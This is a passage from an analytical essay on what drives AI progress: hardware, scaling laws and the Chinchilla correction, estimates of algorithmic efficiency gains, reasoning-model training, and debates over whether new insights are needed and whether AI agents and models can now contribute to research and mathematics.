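Which version scales also depends on the chips. Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on about 1,000 machines with ordinary processors. A year later, researchers at Stanford and the chip company Nvidia trained networks of that size on three machines with graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed mainly for video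 games. Backpropagation had existed for decades before such hardware was available. Other ideas may still lack suitable hardware, so the fact that a method has benefited most from compute so far is weak evidence that it would win on every kind of machine.

### Chess and Go

Sutton's first example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched up to 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalled that researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs were not good losers.

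But Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov a year earlier, and IBM's engineers did more than make it faster for the rematch. They redesigned the chips that scored positions, raising the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to correct faults they had noticed in the first match. Grandmasters also helped prepare its openings. The victory is good evidence for search, but it doesn't show that human knowledge had become a hindrance. The engineers' use of faults from the lost match is also an example of what Harris described.

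Later chess programs provided better evidence for Sutton's argument. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat the leading program Stockfish in 2017 while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, though its neural network did much more arithmetic on each one. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, using a design from Japanese chess that avoids recalculating most of the first layer after each move. By early 2024 they had removed the last of their handwritten scoring rules. Those rules had helped for years and then became unnecessary, as the second premise predicts.

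Faster computers weren't enough in Go. If alpha-beta search always examines the best move first, each extra move it looks ahead multiplies its work by about the square root of the number of legal moves. That factor is about 6 in chess and 16 in Go, so a computer a thousand times faster can look nearly four moves further ahead in chess but only two and a half in Go. Nobody could write a good formula for scoring Go positions either.

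In 2006, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone got around this with a new method. It evaluated a position by playing the rest of the game many times with largely random moves, and it gave more tries to the moves that were doing well. Go programs improved from weak to strong amateur play over the next several years. AlphaGo then combined this kind of search with neural networks.

DeepMind compared networks trained on the same games to measure how much some of the design choices mattered. Switching to a residual network raised AlphaGo's rating by over 600 points, and using one network both to suggest moves and to judge positions added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97 percent of games. Go supports Sutton's claim that search and learning beat handwritten expertise, but computers had been getting vastly faster for decades before anyone knew how to use that speed for Go.

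### Sutton's doubts about language models

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was an open question whether large language models were an example of the bitter lesson, though many people took them as its best proof. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge by imitating what people have written. In his view they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and they have no goal that would make one answer better than another. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case where human knowledge helped at first and was later surpassed.

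This standard is stricter than the one in his essay, where he counted speech recognition as a success for learning even though the systems had learned from huge collections of human speech and text. The stricter standard is also harder to test, because one can call any success that uses human data temporary. Since 2024, developers have moved partly in Sutton's direction by training models on problems where a program can check the answer. But the models still start from human text, and without it they would rarely solve a problem and so would have few rewards to learn from.

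### Scaling laws

Sutton gave no figures for how much learning improves with compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, supplied some in January 2020. They trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the loss fell along smooth curves, some of which held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Making a network of a given size deeper or wider made little difference within broad limits. A formula of this kind, fitted to measurements, is called a scaling law. A simple version is

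loss = E + A / C^α

where C is the training compute and E, A and α are numbers that researchers fit to the results. E is the entropy of the text itself, which no model can remove, and the rest is the reducible loss.

Because the exponent α is small, reducing the loss takes large increases in compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use figures from a 2022 study to calculate that halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Ten times as much compute lowers that loss by about 30 percent. But the improvement is predictable, and Fogelson and colleagues argue that companies kept increasing their investment because of such regularities. This helps explain the spending that cheaper chips alone don't account for.

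People who train a language model also have to divide their compute between the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, or about 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens. Kaplan's group advised putting most of any increase in compute into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger and training it on only 1.9 times as much text.

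In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their methods was to fit the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. The table gives the formula's predicted loss for both models and for a hypothetical model half the size of Chinchilla, trained on half as much text.

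| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| Half-size Chinchilla | 35 billion | 700 billion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.99 |

Chinchilla also did better than Gopher in practice, correctly answering 67.6 percent of the questions on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with Gopher's 60 percent.

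Gundlach and colleagues list three causes that later researchers found for the earlier mistake. Kaplan's group used small models, did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and kept a setting for the start of training constant when it should have varied. A 2024 replication also found errors in DeepMind's fitted constants, though the corrected ones still supported DeepMind's practical advice of about 20 tokens per parameter.

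No one corrected the 2020 advice for over two years. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs. If so, people could hardly have found the mistake by thinking harder in 2020, because they needed the accumulated measurements.

### Compute-equivalent gain

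If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C / f, then f is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. In the table, the half-size Chinchilla reaches the same loss as Gopher with less than a third of the operations, so the better division of compute has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.4. The gain can vary with C.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI published an early estimate of this kind in 2020. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They calculated that Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would have cut the cost only 11-fold over the same period.

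Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI did the same for language models in 2024, using published results for hundreds of models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Training compute had meanwhile grown about ten-million-fold.

When the effects of two causes multiply, credit can be divided between them using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If a new method and new chips each give a tenfold improvement, each accounts for half of the logarithm of the hundredfold total. By that measure, better methods accounted for slightly under 40 percent of the progress in language models, and compute accounted for the rest. These shares don't measure how much progress either would have produced without the other.

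The gain of 22,000 is also a statistical estimate of the combined effect of everything that changed over the period except model size and the amount of data, so it doesn't identify any particular invention. The statistical model behind it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that the rate could be far too high if the laboratories with the most compute also tended to have the best methods.

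### Taking the gain apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain, publishing their results in November 2025 and later revising them. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions (the simple functions that units apply), including Shazeer's gates; ways of representing word order; normalization; learning-rate schedules; and optimizers, which are variants of gradient descent.

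Most changes produced gains of less than 1.5-fold, and even improved normalization and optimizers produced less than twofold. The learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, produced a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the changes seem to solve the same problems.

A gain of 7.9 is far below 22,000. Adding other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token still brought the total to less than 100. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with compute.

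Suppose two designs need the same compute to reach a certain loss, but each halving of the reducible part of that loss takes 200 times as much compute with the old design and 100 times as much with the new one. The new design then has a twofold gain after one halving, fourfold after two and eightfold after three, although neither design has changed. Gundlach and colleagues call such an improvement scale-dependent.

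Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew as loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Modern transformers and ones with 2017-style parts improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later changes gave a roughly constant gain. They then extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the general trend among notable models had reached by 2023, though the largest models used far more.

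| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with compute divided as Kaplan's group advised | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction therefore make up 88 percent of the total. Without the other 12 percent, every model would need 2.6 times as much compute. A company that spends $1 billion on training would have to spend another $1.6 billion.

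The biggest weakness is the extrapolation. The models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, while leading models had thousands of times more. Anson Ho of Epoch AI noted that the first version used LSTM runs of under 10¹⁷ operations to draw conclusions about runs of 10²³, and called the extrapolation heroic. Over such a range, a small change in a curve's slope greatly changes the estimate. The first version gave a total gain of 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The 88 percent share seems more reliable than the total, since the two large changes still accounted for most of the logarithm of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by up to 25 percent.

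It is also possible that nobody has learned to train LSTMs well at large scale. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers and had little reason to do the same for an abandoned design. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They cite plain gradient descent, which researchers long thought much worse than newer optimizers for training transformers, until some found settings that made it nearly as good.

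### A yearly rate without yearly inventions

If gains from an algorithm depend on scale, a steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading. Byrnes gives an example in which people switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and invent nothing more until 2025. As training compute grows over those years, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold. Measured by Epoch AI's method, algorithms would appear to have improved by about 40 percent every year.

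Gundlach and colleagues show that measured growth in efficiency depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. They consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use only some of their parameters for each token. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so by that comparison there is no growth.

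Small developers have also gained much less from algorithmic progress than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain might be only 20-fold for someone who trains with 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in ten years.

Byrnes thinks that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, other than the Chinchilla correction, have saved less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30 percent a year. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, from many small improvements of around 1.2-fold, some of around twofold and an occasional one of around tenfold. Byrnes suspects that some of these are counted twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, which then spend more time waiting for one another, and its engineers might work hard to restore the earlier efficiency. That is a real improvement, but it has already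 been counted if all the new chips are counted as extra compute. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. His arithmetic is still a useful check, since fourfold a year for seven years would be a gain of more than 16,000-fold.

### Better data

Better training text also counts as algorithmic progress in most of these estimates, because it lowers the compute needed to reach a given score. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the gain. Developers once used web pages almost as they found them, but now they filter them heavily, pay experts to write examples, and have large models write text for smaller ones. Millidge also thought that changes in the algorithms themselves had begun to matter more by 2025, particularly in reinforcement learning. He gave data part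 of the credit there too, because models had to become good enough at imitating text before they could earn any rewards.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. (Patel is the podcaster who interviewed Sutton.) For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain over the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 recipe.

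Together, the two improvements produced a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, which is again too high, by nearly the same proportion as in Gundlach's experiments.

Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work let researchers use more compute, for example by preventing gradients from exploding or by fitting a long text into a chip's memory. Such work may save no operations and so have no measurable compute-equivalent gain. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters most for small models like theirs, because large models have the capacity to learn from worse text.

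Byrnes discusses a case that combines all these causes. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 for roughly $43,000. By early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. These guesses illustrate how several moderate improvements can combine into a dramatic one without any of them being a breakthrough.

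### Newer estimates

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used each model's score on a demanding multiple-choice test to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Compute at the frontier had grown about 5,000-fold, while methods shared by all developers had improved only 7.5-fold.

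The result for small models was very different. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much from its compute as the typical small developer, and even models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. So whether compute or method deserves more credit depends on whether the question is how the best model improved or how a given ability came to need less compute. The figures for the best models depend on outside estimates of their compute, since companies such as OpenAI no longer publish it.

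Another approach combines many benchmarks, because any single one soon becomes too easy. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, linking the benchmarks through models that had been tested on several of them. This let them estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same point on the scale. The following table compares the yearly rates, with those for Mertens and colleagues and for Byrnes converted from totals over longer periods.

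| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues in 2024 | Loss of language models, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues in 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold (range 2 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods, one benchmark, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Loss compared with an LSTM, as compute grows | 2.1-fold |
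| Patel and Han | Recipes and text at a fixed, small amount of compute | 1.57-fold |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms after the transformer, without Chinchilla | about 1.3-fold |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI in 2026 | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |

The estimates differ in large part because they measure different things. The lower ones leave out data, reinforcement learning, or the way gains grow with scale. But even estimates of similar things are very uncertain. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found that published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

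Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000-fold figure, wrote in 2026 that almost all the existing estimates, including his own, had been misleading about the causes. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, as he guessed, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The differences between their designs seem too small to explain a gain that large. He concluded that better data and scale-dependent gains must explain most of it, though he wasn't sure even those were enough.

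He also pointed out that abilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent gains. Anthropic has since stated that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, often considerably fewer, including reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted on LessWrong. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. If both figures are right, models far more capable than GPT-4 used at most about five times as much compute. Anthropic's figure leaves out the compute a company uses for experiments, which can be much larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. So compute also affects progress indirectly, by allowing people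 to run the experiments through which they find better methods.

Estimates based on loss miss a growing part of this progress. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all, though *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) still calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the missing part for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on combined benchmarks still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

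### Large gains and insights

Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes made up most of the gain and all the others together added little. They suggest that future progress may depend on new architectures more than on refinements. But a compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute a change saves, not whether the change came from new understanding, so these results don't establish that insight produced most of the gain.

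The transformer has by far the largest gain but only a moderate claim to be an insight. It changed what people built in almost every part of AI. But its designers developed it from a fix for a known failure in translation, mostly to make better use of parallel chips. They couldn't explain why it would improve faster than the LSTM as compute grew. The comparison also groups several inventions together, since even the 2017-style transformer included residual shortcuts and normalization.

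Most of the transformer's 352-fold gain also appeared after its invention. In small experiments the gain is about eightfold. The remaining factor of 44 requires both the design and much more compute, so it can't be credited to either alone. Taking logarithms doesn't solve this problem, because the credit depends on the order of the changes. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer gives a factor of eight if it happens before the compute is added, and 352 if it happens after.

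Researchers may also have found so few scale-dependent improvements because they are hard to recognise. A change that would save a lot of compute in a huge model may do nothing in a small one, or even make it worse, and few people can afford to test it in a huge one. The cost of experiments could therefore explain the short list of large gains as much as the rarity of good ideas does.

The Chinchilla correction fits the definition of an insight better, because it is a general regularity that changed how companies build models. Its gain is only 3.7-fold. The correction came from training more than 400 models to find what earlier measurements had missed, which is close to the origin Harris proposed.

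The 2020 scaling law may have been the most influential finding of the period, because it gave companies a reason to spend far more on training. Within months OpenAI had trained GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. But knowing that loss falls predictably with compute doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, so the finding has no compute-equivalent gain. The accompanying advice to put most of the extra compute into larger models made the largest models less efficient.

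## 2024 to 2026: Whether insights are missing, and whether AI systems can supply them

Much of the recent progress that pretraining loss doesn't capture came from reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. o1 was built on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. The improvement came from further training and from more computation for each answer.

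### How reasoning models learn

OpenAI kept most of its method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025, together with a model called R1. It matched o1 at what Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* presumes was a fraction of the development cost. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by repeating these steps:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code that must pass certain tests.
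2. Have the model write a group of attempts, each with its own reasoning.
3. Mark each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Subtract the group's average from each mark and divide by the standard deviation. Then adjust the weights to make attempts with positive scores more probable and attempts with negative scores less probable.

If one of four attempts is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

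R1-Zero's score on the same olympiad exam rose from 16 to 71 percent during this training. Its reasoning grew longer, and it started going back to check earlier steps, although DeepSeek hadn't trained it on worked examples of this. The reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples.

### A new idea or old parts

Nearly every part of this method was old. In 1992, Ronald Williams, one of the three people who popularised backpropagation, published a rule for making rewarded actions more probable. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models do better at arithmetic when they write out their steps. That same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model attempt problems, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, and trained the model on it.

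A short calculation suggests why the method later became much more powerful. If the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, only 1.6 percent of problems produce a right answer to learn from. That share rises to 81 percent if the chance is 1 in 10. A better base model can therefore learn from about 50 times as many problems with the same learning rule. This resembles the scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found.

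DeepSeek also tried using a separate model to judge each step of the reasoning, and searching through possible continuations as AlphaGo had. Neither of these more elaborate methods worked well enough to keep. Researchers had good reasons to expect both to help, so they could hardly have known in advance that grading only the final answer would be enough.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University cast doubt on how much this training adds. They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. Training seemed mostly to make the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the result may not hold for much longer training.

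Reasoning models still arguably rest on an insight. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with both more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. Within months, this general regularity had changed what every leading company built. People found it by combining working systems, as Harris would have predicted.

### The case that something is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning to an "age of research". He said the previous one ran from 2012 to 2020 and was followed by an age of scaling. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people do. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who does well after 100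 hours would probably have the better career. He wanted to know what the second student has that the first lacks.

Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models are the wrong route. One of his arguments is that their errors compound. If a model has probability e of going wrong at each token and can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1 in 1,000, this is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. But the assumption that a model can never recover is false for reasoning models, which often get answers that long right because they can notice and correct mistakes.

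LeCun's argument about data has held up better. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train a large model. He therefore wants systems that learn from video by predicting abstract features of what comes next rather than every pixel. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so most of those bytes can't be essential.

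The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it still tended to put 0 at the end, whereas people would infer that the task is to copy. Today's language models write and run programs, and often produce proofs that a logic-based checker can verify. Marcus can reasonably call these systems hybrids, but AI companies built them by giving language models tools, without a new theory of how to join networks and symbols.

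In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi argues more broadly that ideas are missing. He says that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that people have found only a few. Evolution, he argues, found them through an enormous search in which each design's success depended on how well a mind grew from it. He points out that models need far more examples than people do, and argues that a person who knew everything a language model knows could do much more with it.

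### The case that the missing ideas will come soon

Demski accepted most of these weaknesses but didn't think they were fundamental. Training on human text limits a model to roughly what people can write. Companies then trained models on people's ratings of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers raised it again. Companies had changed their methods twice in about two years as the old ones neared their limits, and he expected them to do so again.

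He also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. Some entries reached the level of GPT-2 with changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the same text. Large companies could borrow such methods if they ran short of data.

An audience member at an earlier debate had compared this optimism to a game of whack-a-mole, in which each solved problem reveals another. Demski replied that capability researchers can try again after a failed experiment. Nor do people have to solve every problem themselves, because AI systems can take over if they become good enough at AI research.

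One of Demski's examples is now outdated. He wrote in 2025 that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually produced a plausible proof with a basic logical error, and that newer versions only made the errors harder to spot. A year later, models were settling problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. At least in mathematics, overcoming this weakness didn't require replacing language models. Tsvi's point about how many examples these models need still stands.

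### Counting the insights found so far

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried in the late 2010s to forecast AI from the number of insights still missing. It listed major technical insights and their dates, including discoveries judged at least as significant as the LSTM, according to Epoch AI's review of such forecasts. The group fitted a straight line to the running total of insights since 1945, and users of its model could then guess what fraction of the necessary insights people had found.

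Suppose the list has 80 insights from 80 years, or one a year. If these are 80 percent of the insights AI needs, the remaining 20 would take 20 years at that rate. If they are half, the rest would take 80 years, and if they are a tenth, 720 years. The rate comes from the historical record, but the estimate depends mostly on a guess about what fraction of the insights has already been found.

Users who didn't want to pick one fraction could spread their bets with a Pareto distribution. In a simple version, the chance that AI needs more than k times as many insights as people have found is 1/kᵃ, where a smaller a means a longer expected wait. If the count started from zero in 1945 and the forecast dates from 2018, 73 years had passed. After s more years, the total will have grown by a factor of (73 + s)/73, so the chance that it is enough is

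1 − (73 / (73 + s))ᵃ

The model's published results were a 4 percent chance of AI by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100. Setting *a* to about 0.22 roughly reproduces them.

| | a = 0.22 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI needs over ten times the insights found by 2018 | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of AI by 2030 | 3% | 14% |
| Chance of AI by 2050 | 8% | 30% |
| Chance of AI by 2100 | 15% | 53% |

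The list can't show which column is better, because it contains only the insights that people have found.

The formula doesn't include the number of insights, so a looser definition that doubles the count in every period leaves the estimate unchanged. A definition that adds mostly recent work can change it a great deal. Suppose a strict list has 40 insights spread evenly over 80 years, with five in the last ten. A looser list adds 40 more, 25 of them from the last ten years. If each list is half complete, the strict one would take another 80 years to finish, while the looser one would take only about 27 if discoveries continue at the recent rate of three a year. Reasoning models might belong on both lists or on neither, depending on whether an old rule that starts to work counts as an insight.

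The model also leaves out compute, which can turn an old idea into a useful one. Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of 3 percent among those they reviewed. They gave half the weight to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimates how much compute transformative AI would need, by comparison with brains and evolution, and when people could afford it. Cotra's model gave a 47 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050.

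### Timing the next paradigm

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who think general AI is far off because it needs something other than language models. He estimated the wait for a single large advance using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again.

The rule follows from assuming that we are at a random moment in the gap between two paradigms, which gives a 25 percent chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. Nine years had passed since the transformer appeared in 2017. If those nine years are at least three quarters of the gap, the whole gap is at most 12 years, and the next paradigm will arrive within three more years. Alexander dated modern deep learning to 2010, so the same calculation gives a 25 percent chance of something as large as deep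 learning within about five years. This is the Median Group's formula with a = 1 and a much later starting date.

The choice of starting date makes a large difference:

| Latest advance of the relevant size | Years since then | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
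| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

All four advances are on Alexander's own list of landmarks. His figures are a good answer to the claim that a new paradigm must be decades away. But they give the chance of an advance as large as the transformer, and that advance might not be the one general AI needs. If there is an even chance that it is, the 25 percent falls to about 12 percent.

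Alexander expected the growing number of researchers to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and noted that companies already have the chips to scale up a new method quickly. He thought companies wouldn't risk a new paradigm while language models kept improving with scale, but would try the proposals they already had if that improvement stopped. His real disagreement with Tsvi is over those proposals, since Tsvi doubts that any of them contains enough of the missing ideas. The history of Go is a reason for caution, because faster chips alone weren't enough there.

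### What AI systems do in research

Both forecasts extrapolate from the rate at which people made discoveries, which may be a poor guide if AI systems can make them too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It relies on agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

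In November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October agents had completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. The estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

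Even a modest gain in reliability can matter a lot for longer projects. If a project consists of five consecutive tasks, and agents have a 23 percent chance of completing each one, they will complete the project unaided about 0.06 percent of the time. At 46 percent, they will complete it about 2 percent of the time, or 32 times as often. This assumes that failures are independent and that nobody retries a failed task. The estimates also depend on which tasks researchers hand over, and researchers probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve.

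METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress using time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

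The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

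Harris's distinction between insight and engineering matters most for tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check success quickly, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is good.

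Other evidence is more favourable to the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for the company's 2025 models. They also cite a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Si's group later had 43 researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, spending more than 100 hours on each. Ratings of the AI ideas then fell much more than ratings of the human ones. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, but the experiment shows why an idea that sounds original has to be tested before it counts as an insight.

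### Proofs in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs.

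In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating this number is off by at most about 1.1 million, and similar limits hold for numbers of any size.

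The October papers look partly like very fast accumulation. No mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 problems, and some of those problems may have needed only a known method that nobody had thought to apply. But accumulation can't easily explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because many of the best mathematicians had tried every method they knew on it. A proof that succeeds where they failed almost certainly contains an idea, or a combination of ideas, that they had missed.

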